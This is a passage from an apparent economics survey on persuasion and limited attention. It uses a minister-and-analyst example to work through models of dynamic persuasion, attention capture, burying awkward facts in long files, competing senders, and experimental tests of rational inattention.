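So far, the receiver has had a single report and has decided once how closely to read it. But many briefings take place over time, as when an analyst talks a minister through the evidence for an hour or a committee hears witnesses for weeks. The receiver can stop listening and decide at any moment. Time already spent gives the receiver no reason to stay, so the sender has to make it worthwhile to keep listening at every point.

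### A pitch that takes time

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, added time to the prosecutor's problem. The sender still wants the same action in both states. But evidence now takes time to produce, and while the sender produces it, both sides bear a cost *c* per unit of time. The sender can choose any kind of evidence, but stronger evidence turns up less often. If the receiver's belief is *p*, news that would move it to *q* arrives at the rate

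λ*p*(1 − *p*)/|*q* − *p*|,

where λ measures how fast the sender can produce evidence. The receiver can walk away at any moment, and the sender can't make binding promises about what will come next.

Suppose that the vaccination programme has a 30% chance of working. The minister's payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 for each hour of listening. The analyst wants the programme extended and searches it for a fatal flaw while the minister watches. If the programme would fail, the analyst finds flaws at an average rate of one per hour, and if it would work, there are none to find. If no flaw has turned up, the minister's belief that the programme would work reaches 50% after 51 minutes and 60% after 75.

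The analyst would like to stop after 51 minutes. That would reproduce the prosecutor's original report, and the minister would extend 60% of such programmes. But the minister would listen for 39 minutes on average and be right 70% of the time, the same as with no briefing. A minister who foresees this rejects the programme at once. If the search continues until the 75th minute, the minister extends half of such programmes and is right 80% of the time. The extra accuracy is worth 0.10 to the minister and the time spent listening takes away 0.044, so the minister would attend this briefing. However, the analyst can't promise to search that long and still prefers to stop after 51 minutes.

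Che and colleagues prove that for any positive cost there is an equilibrium in which no persuasion occurs. The minister expects nothing useful and is about to reject the programme. The analyst has only an instant to change the minister's mind, so the analyst looks for the weakest evidence that would do it, because weak evidence turns up fastest. But evidence that only just brings the minister to 50% has no value for the decision, so the minister is right not to listen.

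A more optimistic minister can get more information from the same analyst. Suppose the minister expects the search to last 75 minutes. If the analyst stops after 51 and asks for a decision, the minister waits for the search to resume. Stopping early gains the analyst nothing, so the analyst continues, as the minister expected. The same reasoning supports other targets. The lowest target that would persuade this minister to listen is about 53%, and the minister would then extend 56% of such programmes. As the costs approach zero, the possible outcomes range from the prosecutor's original report to full disclosure.

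Low costs therefore make persuasion possible but don't guarantee it, since the collapse remains an equilibrium at every positive cost. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium a real minister and analyst will reach. A rule on what every briefing must cover would presumably help, because the minister would no longer have to trust the analyst.

Che and colleagues call searching for flaws *confidence building*. The analyst could instead look for a rare, striking success, which might convince the minister immediately, but the minister loses confidence while none appears. A third method divides the effort between the two searches so that the minister's belief stays constant until one of them produces a result. Confidence building is quickest when the minister is close to the target. If the target is below about 94% and the analyst gains more from an extension than the minister does, relative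 to their costs, the analyst builds confidence throughout. All extensions then come at the same minute, and rejections come at random moments before it. An analyst with less to gain searches for a striking success when the minister is very sceptical, and gives up if none appears.

Sometimes the sender has the receiver's attention only for short periods. Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, gives the example of a founder in a lift who asks an investor for $0.6 billion. The business will be worth either $1 billion or nothing, with even odds. The best single pitch succeeds half the time, but if it fails, the investor's belief that the business will be worth $1 billion drops to 20%, too low for a second pitch to work. A weaker opening pitch succeeds only 40% of the time, but a failure leaves the investor's belief at one third, and the founder can then follow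 up with the stronger pitch. This sequence raises the overall chance of success to 64% but lowers the investor's expected profit from $100 million to $76 million.

### When the sender wants the receiver's time

A consultant who bills by the hour, or the owner of a website that sells advertising, may want to hold the receiver's attention without caring what the receiver decides. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, prove that such a sender can achieve any feasible pattern of stopping times by eventually revealing the whole truth and sending no other message before then. Promising the whole truth makes waiting as attractive as possible, and the receiver gets no earlier message that would make deciding early more attractive.

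Suppose the minister thinks the programme is equally likely to work or fail and attends a one-hour briefing every week, again at a cost of 0.05 each. At each briefing, there is a chance *r* that the decisive fact arrives. The chance is the same whether or not the programme works, so a briefing without the fact leaves the minister's belief at 50%. Deciding now gives a payoff of 0.5. Waiting for the fact gives a payoff of 1, minus 0.05 for each of the 1/*r* briefings that this takes on average. The minister therefore stays if

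1 − 0.05/*r* ≥ 0.5,

which means that *r* must be at least 10%. In general, the lowest rate that keeps the receiver listening is the cost per period divided by the value of learning the truth, here 0.05/0.5.

At a rate of 12%, the minister would attend 8.3 briefings on average and have a net payoff of 0.58. The minister would strictly prefer to stay, so the sender could lower the rate a little without losing the minister. At 8%, the average wait would be 12.5 briefings and staying would give a net payoff of 0.375, so the minister would decide at the start, without attending any briefings. The sender therefore chooses 10%, where the minister is indifferent between continuing and stopping. The minister attends ten briefings on average and always makes the right decision, but the net payoff is 0.5, the same as with no briefings.

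Because their belief stays at 50%, the minister faces the same choice every week. In 12% of cases, the minister attends 20 briefings without learning anything. The effort of attending them adds up to 1, twice what the truth was worth, but the minister has as much reason to attend the 21st as the first.

Other schedules can hold the minister for the same average of ten briefings. The sender could announce that the truth will come at the tenth, or group the briefings in blocks of three, with a 30% chance of the truth only at the end of each block. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare blocks to the advertisements that streaming services don't let their users skip. With a constant cost per period, as here, a fixed date is best for a sender who values each additional hour less than the one before, while a constant chance at every briefing is best for one who values each additional hour more.

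If the minister initially thinks the programme has a 30% chance of working, learning the truth is worth only 0.3, and the sender can't hold the minister for more than six briefings on average. But the sender can make the minister less certain. At the first briefing, the sender reveals in 45 cases out of 100 that the programme would fail, and in five that it would work. In the remaining 50, the minister considers success and failure equally likely and stays on for a 10% chance of learning the truth at each later briefing. This suits a sender who values the longest stays most.

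Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, study senders and receivers who discount the future and may start from different beliefs. If the minister thinks the programme probably works and the sender thinks it probably doesn't, the sender can keep the minister listening for a long time by promising proof that it works, which the sender doesn't expect to have to deliver. Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". They also compare news tailored to each receiver with news that is the same for everyone. Tailored news comes more slowly, but every receiver stays until they learn the truth. When everyone gets the same news, it has to come faster, and some receivers leave only partly informed.

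### Trading time against approval

Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, allow the sender to care about both when the receiver stops and what the receiver does. They ask which combinations of stopping time and final belief a sender can bring about. As usual, the final beliefs must average to the prior. In addition, at every time *t* before the last possible stopping time,

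E[*U*(μ_τ, τ) | τ > *t*] ≥ *U*(E[μ_τ | τ > *t*], *t*).

Here τ is the time at which the receiver stops listening, μ_τ is the receiver's belief at that time, and *U* is the payoff from the best action minus the cost of the time spent. The left side is the payoff a receiver who is still listening can expect from continuing. The right side is the payoff from acting now on the average of the beliefs that are still possible.

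This rules out some plans that look plausible. Suppose the minister starts with a 30% belief that a programme works. The analyst identifies half of the programmes as failures in the first minute, then wants to keep the minister for another hour before recommending the rest, which have a 60% chance of working. The minister won't stay, because nothing in that hour would change the 60% belief. If the analyst instead releases all the news at the end of the hour, the minister gains 0.10 from a better decision and loses 0.05 by listening, and so stays.

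For a minister who starts at 30% and loses 0.05 per hour, the sender's options are as follows.

| Belief at which the minister extends | Programmes extended | Longest average time | Decision quality | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 hours | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 hours | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 40% | 4 hours | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 30% | 6 hours | 1.00 | 0.70 |

An analyst who wants only the extension chooses the first row, and the minister decides no better than without a briefing. A consultant who wants only the minister's time chooses the last row, and the minister makes the right decision every time. The minister's net payoff is the same in both cases, but the people who depend on the vaccination programme are much better off with the consultant.

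Each additional hour reduces extensions by five percentage points. A sender who values every hour equally should therefore choose the most hours in the table if an hour is worth more to them than those five points, and the fewest if it is worth less. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that if a sender's payoff is the sum of a value for attention and a value for the action, the sender either behaves exactly like one who wants only attention or persuades the receiver all at once at a fixed time.

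The two aims can also interact. In a 2026 revision, Koh and colleagues consider a prosecutor who gains more from a conviction after a long, well-publicized trial. The prosecutor should search for proof of innocence, so that acquittals come early and convictions late. If the prosecutor can instead use delay to obtain a plea bargain, it is better to search for proof of guilt, so that convictions come early. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Accelerator and Brake*, study a sender who wants the receiver to stop neither too early nor too late, because too much effort may lead to a dead end. The sender needs at most two disclosures, one before the ideal stopping time to encourage the receiver to continue and another after it to discourage further effort.

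The revision also applies the method to a central bank that wants to slow investment in a boom and speed it up in a slump. The bank should reveal middling conditions first and extreme ones last. Koh and colleagues liken this to central banks withholding their forecasts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison is loose, since the Bank of Canada explained that conditions were too uncertain to forecast, which is different from concealing a known state.

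### Keeping a promise without commitment

With a 10% chance of revealing the truth each week, the sender has no reason to change the plan later, because it is already the harshest one the minister will accept. But if the truth is due on a fixed date, a minister who has attended nine briefings has only one more hour to wait for a gain of 0.5, so the sender could postpone the truth for several more weeks. A minister who foresees this may not attend any briefings.

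Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sender can solve this problem by releasing some information along the way. In the example, the sender could raise the minister's chance of being right by five percentage points a week, from 50% to 95% after nine briefings. The gain from waiting for the tenth is then only 0.05, which equals the loss from waiting, so any postponement would make the minister leave. The method works because the sender can't take information back. Koh and colleagues extend the result to any sender and receiver preferences, and find that the sender only needs to commit for an instant at a time.

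This is consistent with the collapse that Che and colleagues found. Koh and colleagues show that a sender can keep a receiver listening without long-term promises, but not that a distrustful receiver will always start listening. Their sender can also release any amount of information at once, whereas Che and colleagues' sender needs time to produce it.

### When the receiver can learn only so fast

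In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) model a sender, such as a social media platform, that earns money from the receiver's engagement. The receiver can take in only a limited amount of information per hour. The sender does best by sending rare but highly informative messages, and the receiver again ends up no better off than with no information.

In their main numerical example, rescaled to the minister's payoffs, the minister starts at even odds and can absorb 0.05 nats an hour. At a cost of 0.05 an hour, each nat costs 1, as in some of the earlier examples.

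| Who controls the information | Right decisions | Average time | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | 73% | 2.2 hours | 0.62 |
| A sender who profits from all engagement | 92% | 8.5 hours | 0.50 |
| A sender who profits only from irrelevant content | 73% | 4.6 hours | 0.50 |

The sender who profits from all engagement offers only relevant information, but makes the minister learn more of it than the minister would choose to. Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" of recommendation algorithms, but note that a teacher could use the same method to make students who care only about a test learn more of the tested material than they otherwise would. A sender who profits only from irrelevant content, such as advertisements that users click on, gives the minister exactly the relevant information the minister would have chosen, but mixes in enough irrelevant material to use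 up the rest of the minister's gain. In this example, the irrelevant material takes up slightly more than half of the time.

Lipnowski and colleagues proved that with two states, no report leads to better decisions than the full file. Here, however, the sender raises accuracy from 73% to 92%, because the minister can no longer save effort by skimming. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, absorbing less of a report takes less effort, but a briefing takes up the same hour however little the minister absorbs.

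The sender's power also depends on being able to shift the minister's beliefs in a single jump. Hébert and Zhong give an example in which beliefs can move only gradually, and the receiver gets the outcome they would have chosen themselves. A minister whose confidence rises gradually towards 92% passes 73% on the way, and can stop there. A department that pays consultants by the hour might therefore require them to report findings as they emerge, so that they can't hold them all back for one decisive session.

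## Allowing for more documents and more senders

So far the minister has dealt with one sender at a time. The minister can guard against a selective briefing by asking for the full file, consulting a second adviser, or requiring everyone to disclose the problems they know about. The extra material can protect the minister, but because reading takes effort, it can also leave the minister worse off. The outcome depends largely on whether the minister can tell what is worth reading before reading it.

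### When the sender has to make an effort too

In *Modes of Communication*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) treat communication as joint work by the sender and the receiver. Their example is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute can judge only whether the author is likely to prove theorems correctly. The proof itself counts more when the reader has more time and the author has written more clearly.

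In the model, the sender chooses an effort *x* and the receiver an effort *y*, both between 0 and 1. The message gets through with probability *xy*, in which case the receiver learns whether the proposed action would benefit them. If either makes no effort, the receiver learns nothing.

Suppose the minister gains 1 from extending a programme that works, loses 1 from extending one that fails, and gets 0 from rejecting it. The analyst gains 1 from any extension and doesn't know what the minister will conclude from the evidence. An effort of *x* lowers a person's payoff by *x*³/6. If the programme's chance of working, α, is below one half, the minister extends it only after understanding a favourable message. Each side then sets the benefit of a little more effort equal to its cost:

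α*y* = *x*²/2 and α*x* = *y*²/2.

The solution with positive effort is *x* = *y* = 2α. For a programme with a 40% chance of working, both efforts are 0.8, and the message gets through 64% of the time. If the analyst's gain from an extension is halved, the analyst's effort falls to 0.50 and the minister's to 0.63, and the message gets through only 32% of the time. The minister's own stake has not changed, but the minister makes less effort to listen because the analyst explains less well.

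When the programme has a 49% chance of working, both sides make almost the maximum effort and the minister's net payoff is 0.31. At 51%, the minister would extend the programme without any explanation. An explanation could then only turn the minister against it, so the analyst stops explaining and the minister's net payoff drops to 0.02. The chance of working has to reach 66% before the minister is as well off as at 49%. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that a receiver can be worse off when a sender's interests move closer to the receiver's, because the sender starts to expect approval without an explanation.

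The collapse has two exceptions. If the minister knows the analyst has the answer, the minister may treat a missing explanation as a bad sign, which can force the analyst to provide one. The collapse also doesn't occur if the receiver has to understand the advice to carry it out, as a chess player has to understand a coach's advice.

The analyst in this model never sends too much. But Dewatripont and Tirole note that managers sometimes flood a board of directors with minor information, and that patent attorneys cite many loosely related patents so that a hurried examiner won't focus on the closest ones. Sending very little would be easier but would look suspicious. They sketch a small model of this, and a numerical example follows.

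Of 100 programmes, 70 work, and the minister has time to read one document about each. One document is enough to show whether a programme works in 40% of cases. The rest need two, and only the analyst knows which programmes those are. The analyst sends one document for each of the 28 working programmes that need only one, and two for each of the other 72. The minister can't tell from one of the two documents whether a programme works, but extends all 72 because 42 of them do. The minister is therefore right about 70 of the 100 programmes, the same as without any documents, whereas a minister with time to read both would always be right.

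The tactic fails if most programmes are easy to explain. If one document were enough in 60% of cases, fewer than half of the programmes with two documents would work, and the minister would reject them.

### Experts who compete for attention

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) extends this model to a receiver who faces several decisions, each with its own expert. The receiver has a fixed amount of attention, so paying more attention to one expert leaves less for the others.

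Suppose two experts each want the minister to approve a programme, with the same payoffs of 1 and −1 as before. If an expert explains a programme well, the probability that the minister learns the truth about it is the square root of its share of the minister's attention. If the expert makes no effort, the probability is half that. The first programme has a 30% chance of working, and its expert explains it well.

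The first expert is harmed most by a rival who has nearly convinced the minister. If the rival's programme has a 20% chance of working, it takes 31% of the minister's attention, and the minister learns the truth about the first programme 83% of the time. If it has a 40% chance, it takes 64% of the attention, and the minister learns the truth about the first programme only 60% of the time. If it has a 60% chance, the minister would approve it anyway, so its expert stops explaining it. Reading about it then becomes less productive, and its share of attention falls back to 31%.

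An expert whose programme the minister already favours wants the opposite, since attention can only hurt the expert's case. In a 2013 version of the paper, Persson shows that such an expert will spend resources promoting another topic that interests the receiver, even if the expert has no stake in it. For example, an analyst who wants to avoid discussing a vaccine's side effects could add an interesting item about cold storage to the agenda.

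Persson then lets the number of experts vary. The receiver can examine only two proposals in depth. To be considered, an expert must first send the receiver a *cue*, a short, truthful indication of how promising the proposal is, such as a one-page summary. Sending and reading a cue both take effort.

If sending a summary is expensive, only experts with strong proposals do it, because a weak proposal is less likely to win approval even if the receiver examines it. Any proposal whose summary arrives is then strong, so the receiver can pick two without reading the summaries. As sending gets cheaper, experts with weak proposals send summaries too, and the receiver has to read them to find the strong proposals. When sending costs almost nothing, there are too many weak proposals for the search to be worthwhile, and the receiver picks at random.

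On the receiver's side, suppose ten proposals are strong and the rest are weak. Examining a strong proposal is worth 0.4 to the minister, and examining a weak one is worth 0.1. Reading a summary lowers the minister's payoff by 0.02. The table takes the number of proposals as given.

| Proposals received | What the minister does | Net payoff per proposal examined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Picks two without reading any summaries | 0.40 |
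| 50 | Reads about five summaries for each strong proposal found | 0.31 |
| 100 | Reads about nine for each | 0.22 |
| 500 | Picks two without reading any summaries | 0.11 |

Persson reserves the term *information overload* for this outcome, in which the receiver gets more cues, reads fewer of them and does worse. Simon had argued that an abundance of information makes it necessary to allocate attention, and Persson adds that this abundance can also make the receiver allocate attention less well.

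The overload arises because each expert ignores how their own submission makes the others harder to find. A single sponsor of all the proposals would send only two strong ones. Overload also discourages experts from improving their proposals, since the minister is unlikely to notice the improvement. A minister may therefore do better by capping submissions or charging for them, even though some good proposals will never arrive.

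Persson gives the example of a Swedish retirement scheme that encouraged people to choose five funds from a list of 456. A third of those eligible made no active choice and went into the default fund. Overload is a likely reason, though some may have trusted the default.

### Burying an awkward fact

A single sender may create the same overload on purpose. Suppose the minister already favours the programme and the analyst knows of an awkward fact that might change his or her mind. Without a disclosure rule, the analyst would leave the fact out. Persson shows that if a rule requires the analyst to include it, the analyst surrounds it with irrelevant material, and sends more of that material the easier it is to send.

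The arithmetic favours the analyst. If a file contains *n* documents, *k* of them relevant, and the minister reads *m* at random, the chance of missing every relevant one is

C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* documents from *a*. For a minister who reads five documents, this gives the following chances.

| Documents in the file | Finds the only relevant one | Finds at least one of three | Finds all three |
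|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 60% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5% | 14% | 0.006% |

The last column applies if the minister can see the problem only by combining several documents, such as a cost table, a footnote that redefines one of the table's columns, and a contract. Doubling the file from five documents to ten then nearly always hides the problem.

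The minister may also stop reading. Suppose that the programme has a 70% chance of working, that one document shows whether it does, and that the minister gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Reading five documents at random raises the chance of a right decision by 0.3 × 5/*n*. If the effort of reading five lowers the minister's payoff by 0.05, reading them is worthwhile only when the file has at most 30 documents. With a longer file, the minister reads nothing and extends the programme, as would happen without the rule, even though the analyst has obeyed it.

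This happens only when the receiver already leans towards the action the sender wants. If the minister would otherwise reject the programme, the analyst has to change the minister's mind and so wants the favourable facts to be easy to find. Officials should therefore be most suspicious of a thick file when they were already inclined to approve the proposal.

Persson's main illustration is bank fees. A study of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long, and none of the banks put the key information about fees on a single page. The British consumer authority, the Office of Fair Trading, warned that credit card companies could create "noise" by increasing the quantity and complexity of information. Long documents also protect companies from lawsuits, so neither example proves that the companies were hiding anything, but customers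 have the same difficulty finding the fee whatever the reason.

### Plain formats and complicated products

When a sender can bury an awkward fact in a long document, the natural remedy is to regulate the format as well as the content. If the sender must state the fact in plain words on the first page, the length of the document no longer matters. Persson argues that the sender may then complicate the product itself, so that even an accurate and clearly written description takes too long to understand.

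Suppose the vaccination programme is worth £6 million before the supplier's charge, which is equally likely to be zero or £10 million. The expected charge is £5 million, so a minister who reads nothing extends the programme, for an expected gain of £1 million. Under a plain-format rule, the minister reads the charge and extends the programme only if the charge is zero, which raises the expected gain to £3 million.

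The supplier responds by splitting the charge into *N* separate items for delivery, storage, licences and so on. Each is either zero or £10/*N* million, and the supplier explains each one clearly. The minister has time for two of them and, as in Persson's model, can't infer anything about one item from another. If both turn out to be high, the minister's estimate of the total charge in millions becomes

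2 × 10/*N* + (*N* − 2) × 5/*N* = 5 + 10/*N*.

With eleven items, this is £5.9 million, still less than the programme is worth. The minister therefore extends the programme whatever the two items show, even though every item is plain and accurate. The expected gain falls back to £1 million.

The weak point is the assumption that one item reveals nothing about the others. A minister who knew that the supplier had divided one charge into eleven equal parts could work out the total from any one of them. Persson rules this out by assuming that the receiver doesn't know how the new set of items relates to the original one. This assumption is more plausible when some items offset others, as with a purchase that combines a list price, fees, taxes, discounts and reward points.

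Persson also gives examples from food labelling. Producers must list ingredients but not "incidental additives", so they have a reason to replace an unpopular ingredient with several additives that do the same job. This seems to be more an example of a gap in the disclosure rule than of complexity, since even a shopper with unlimited attention would not find the additives on the label.

If the product itself is too complicated, a regulator may have to intervene in its design. That is harder than regulating a form, and the industry is likely to resist. In 2008 the American Bankers Association and other industry groups strongly opposed such intervention after Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that better disclosure alone could not solve all the problems credit card customers faced. A ministry that commissions a programme is in a stronger position than a shopper, because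 it can insist on a single all-inclusive price before anyone writes a briefing.

### Two rivals and one choice

Competition between senders can also help an inattentive receiver. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Vasudha Jain and Mark Whitmeyer study two senders who each want the receiver to choose their product. In their example, the receiver is a doctor, who would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

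Suppose two companies offer vaccines and the minister must buy one. Each vaccine has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. The minister gets 1 if the chosen vaccine works, and the attention cost is *k* times the average squared change in belief about each vaccine, with *k* equal to 1.

If both companies disclose everything, the minister does best to read one company's file until the minister thinks the chance that its vaccine works is either 25% or 75%. At 75%, the minister buys that vaccine. At 25%, the minister buys the other one without reading about it. The chosen vaccine works 62.5% of the time, so the minister's payoff is 0.5625 after subtracting an attention cost of 0.0625.

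Now suppose that the first company publishes only enough to move the minister's belief about its vaccine to 40% or 60%. The minister reads that and then turns to the second company's file. If the first vaccine is at 60%, the minister reads until the second reaches 35% or 85%. If the first is at 40%, the minister reads until the second reaches 15% or 65%. The minister then buys the vaccine with the higher figure.

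The minister still buys the first company's vaccine half of the time, the chosen vaccine still works 62.5% of the time, and the total attention cost is still 0.0625. The company gains nothing by withholding information, so full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium, whereas a single sender would restrict what the minister learned.

Jain and Whitmeyer prove that full disclosure is an equilibrium when *k* is above 0.5 and the chance that each product is good lies between 1/(4*k*) and 1 − 1/(4*k*). That range is 25% to 75% when *k* is 1 and 12.5% to 87.5% when *k* is 2. Within this range, the minister wants to read only one file, so the other is still available if a company withholds information.

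Outside this range, or when attention takes little effort, the minister wants to learn from both files and has no such reserve. If attention takes no effort, a company can gain when its file on a failing vaccine leaves a tiny chance that the vaccine works, rather than ruling it out. The minister then also checks the rival's file, and buys the first company's vaccine if the rival's has certainly failed. When the minister reads its file first, the company's chance of a sale rises from 50% to nearly 75%. If attention takes any effort, a small enough chance has no effect, because the minister doesn't bother to check the rival's file.

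The minister can therefore benefit when attention takes a lot of effort, as the judge who faced one prosecutor did. But competition guarantees only as much information as the minister would have chosen to absorb. A minister who read both files completely would buy a working vaccine 75% of the time instead of 62.5%, and patients might well prefer that.

Full disclosure is also not the only equilibrium. If the minister expects both files to be empty and opens neither, a company gains nothing by publishing more because the minister won't see it.

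### Why the two models disagree

| | Persson | Jain and Whitmeyer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what is relevant | Takes effort | Takes no effort |
| Attention for close study | A fixed amount | Available at a cost |
| Senders | One, or as many as find it worth entering | Two |
| Decision | Whether to accept each proposal | Which of two products to choose |

The first difference explains the results on burial. If the minister could go straight to the one relevant document, it wouldn't matter whether the file held five documents or 500. Jain and Whitmeyer assume that the receiver can do this, so in their model a sender can withhold information but can't bury it.

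They consider senders whose less informative reports are harder to learn from, and find that full disclosure can still be an equilibrium. This covers a company that writes vaguely, but not one that publishes everything and adds 400 useless pages. If only one company did that, the minister could presumably read the other's file, but competition would not help if both did.

The type of decision matters just as much. When the minister must buy one of two vaccines, learning that one is bad is a reason to buy the other, so either file can replace the other. When the minister decides on each programme separately, the second expert's file contains nothing about the first programme, so the second expert can compete for attention but can't make up for what the first expert leaves out. Jain and Whitmeyer note that their result also fails if the receiver has a good enough alternative to both products,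 such as buying neither.

So an official who wants to be protected by rivalry should ask two suppliers to compete for one contract and give both the same short template. An open invitation to submit ideas is closer to Persson's model.

### Opponents who report on the same fact

Rival departments often argue about one programme instead of proposing one each. In that case, whether a second sender helps depends on what it allows the first to do. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies two senders who always report truthfully but choose how often to report, within a limited budget.

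Suppose outbreaks of a disease last half a month on average and the calm periods between them last a month. One agency wants the minister to believe there is an outbreak, and another wants the minister to believe there is none. The minister either goes by the latest report or ignores all reports and assumes calm, an assumption that is right 67% of the time. With these figures, going by the reports is worthwhile only if they arrive at least once a month on average during calm periods.

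The first agency's reporting rates in calm periods and during outbreaks can add up to at most two a month. On its own, it reports at a rate of one a month in calm periods, just enough to keep the minister's trust, and one a month during outbreaks. The minister is still right only 67% of the time. If the second agency adds one report a month in calm periods, the first no longer needs to report then and reports at a rate of two a month during outbreaks. The minister then believes there is an outbreak 44% of the time instead of 33%, but is no more accurate.

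The second agency stays silent unless it can send more than two reports a month, because fewer reports would help the agency it opposes. If it can send four, it reports calm periods often enough to help the minister, who is then right 78% of the time. This result depends on the minister mechanically following the latest report and drawing no conclusion from silence.

Whether adding a rival source helps also depends on the rival's honesty. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study sources that can misstate facts but lose more the larger the misstatement. Adding a source with the opposite bias improves the receiver's decisions if that source loses enough by misstating facts. Otherwise it may add its own distortions. Their model doesn't limit the receiver's attention, so the result doesn't cover overload.

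### Dividing exposure between advocates

A secretary who can't make two opposed camps disclose their evidence can still decide how much space each gets. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) works out how to divide that space. One camp wants the minister's estimate of a programme's effect to be as high as possible, and the other as low as possible. Each has a set of genuine studies and can withhold any of them but not alter them.

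In their example, a fifth of all studies find an effect of 9 and the rest find 4, so the average is 5. Suppose each camp has 100 studies, and the secretary gives each study a space of equal size before anyone knows the results. If a camp withholds a study, its space stays blank. The high camp publishes its 20 nines, and the low camp publishes its 80 fours. The minister averages what is on the page:

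(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.

The two camps' selection effects cancel out. A study above the current average raises it and one below lowers it, so both camps use the average they jointly produce as their cutoff. Deviations above the true mean balance those below it, however lopsided the distribution is.

If each camp can move its unused space to the studies it does publish, the 20 nines expand to fill half of the briefing and the fours fill the other half, so the average becomes (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. An editor who insists on equal numbers of studies from each side gets the same average. The first rule produced the correct result because it gave the two camps equal opportunities, which they used very unequally. Under that rule, a rare result has little influence because it has only its own space.

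Equal space is right only if both camps draw on the same kind of evidence. Otherwise, the camp with the larger favourable errors should get less. Suppose the true effect is 5, but the high camp's studies are noisy and give estimates of 1 or 9 equally often, while the low camp's give 4 or 6. With equal space, the high camp publishes its 9s, the low camp publishes everything, and the average is 6.3. To bring the average back to 5, the secretary must give the high camp only 20% of the space.

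The secretary has to set the shares before seeing the results, but the right shares may depend on those results. Cao and Sun give a case in which the true effect is 6 with probability 80% and 4 otherwise, and which camp has the noisier studies depends on the true effect. The best fixed division gives the high camp 61% of the space. This reduces the expected squared error from 0.090 under equal shares to 0.059, but no fixed division removes the error completely.

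Even when the average is right, it is less precise than it would be with all the studies. If there are many studies and their results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection raises the variance of the minister's estimate by 25%.

The rule requires the secretary to register every study in advance and to stop a camp from splitting one study into several entries or replacing it with another. These measures would also prevent the kind of burial that Persson describes, since a camp could not add new documents to the file.

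Cao and Sun's receiver is naive about selection, not rationally inattentive. The minister reads everything on the page without effort and averages it as if nobody had selected it. "Attention" in their title means the prominence that the secretary assigns. A more sceptical minister would notice that the high camp had left 80 of its 100 spaces blank and would guess that the missing studies had found smaller effects. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people are less sceptical of missing information than they should be, but these don't show that people ignore it completely. Their result also doesn't cover how the secretary should deal with a minister who reads only the first page.

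## Testing whether real decision-makers behave as the models say

Nobody can observe attention directly, since an official may stare at a page for ten minutes and take in nothing. As Caplin pointed out, a list of the official's choices doesn't show what the official took in either, unless it also includes what was true in each case.

Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, showed that a rationally inattentive receiver could produce a record of this kind if and only if the record meets two conditions. To check these conditions, the tester needs to know the receiver's payoffs but doesn't have to guess the attention cost.

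### Two conditions on a record of choices

One condition, *no improving action switches*, requires receivers to make good use of what they have learned. Across all the cases where a receiver took a given action, switching to any other action must not have raised the average payoff. Suppose a minister has decided on 100 programmes, with a payoff of 1 for each right decision.

| | Would have worked | Would have failed |
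|---|---|---|
| Extended | 60 | 5 |
| Rejected | 20 | 15 |

The minister was right 75 times. But 20 of the 35 rejected programmes would have worked, so extending those 35 as well would have made the minister right 80 times. No attention cost can explain this record, because the minister could have done better without reading any more.

The other condition, *no improving attention cycles*, compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose two ministers each make many decisions about programmes that are equally likely to work or fail. A right decision is worth 1 in routine cases and 3 in major ones.

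| | Right in routine cases | Right in major cases | Payoff from one of each | Payoff with the accuracies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | 70% | 85% | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Minister B | 85% | 70% | 2.95 | 3.25 |

Minister B would gain 0.30 by swapping how carefully B reads about major and routine cases. The swap would take the same total attention, so B is misallocating attention.

Minister A passes, and A's record also bounds the attention cost. Going from 70% to 85% accuracy would have gained A 0.15 in a routine case, but A didn't do it, so the extra attention must cost at least 0.15. In a major case the same improvement was worth 0.45 and A did make it, so the extra attention costs at most 0.45. For B, the same reasoning gives a cost of at least 0.45 and at most 0.15, which is impossible.

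If a record meets both conditions, some attention cost can explain it. The test is fairly easy to pass. A minister with a fixed capacity who is right 75% of the time at any stakes would pass, and so would one who never reads anything. A mutual information cost is much harder to fit. Under the logit rule, a minister who is right 70% of the time when 1 is at stake should be right 93% of the time when 3 is at stake. Minister A is right only 85% of the time, and so passes Caplin and Dean's test but doesn't fit mutual information.

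### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these conditions on students at New York University and Columbia. In each round, a student saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen, and the payoff from each action depended on how many were red. There was no time limit and no charge for looking. Anyone willing to count could always be right, so the mistakes reflect how much effort the students thought a right answer was worth.

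In the experiment on stakes, 52 students had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A right answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, but some students were almost always right even at the lowest reward, and others did little better than guessing at the highest. Of the students, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition, 17% violated the condition on attention, and 2% violated the condition on actions.

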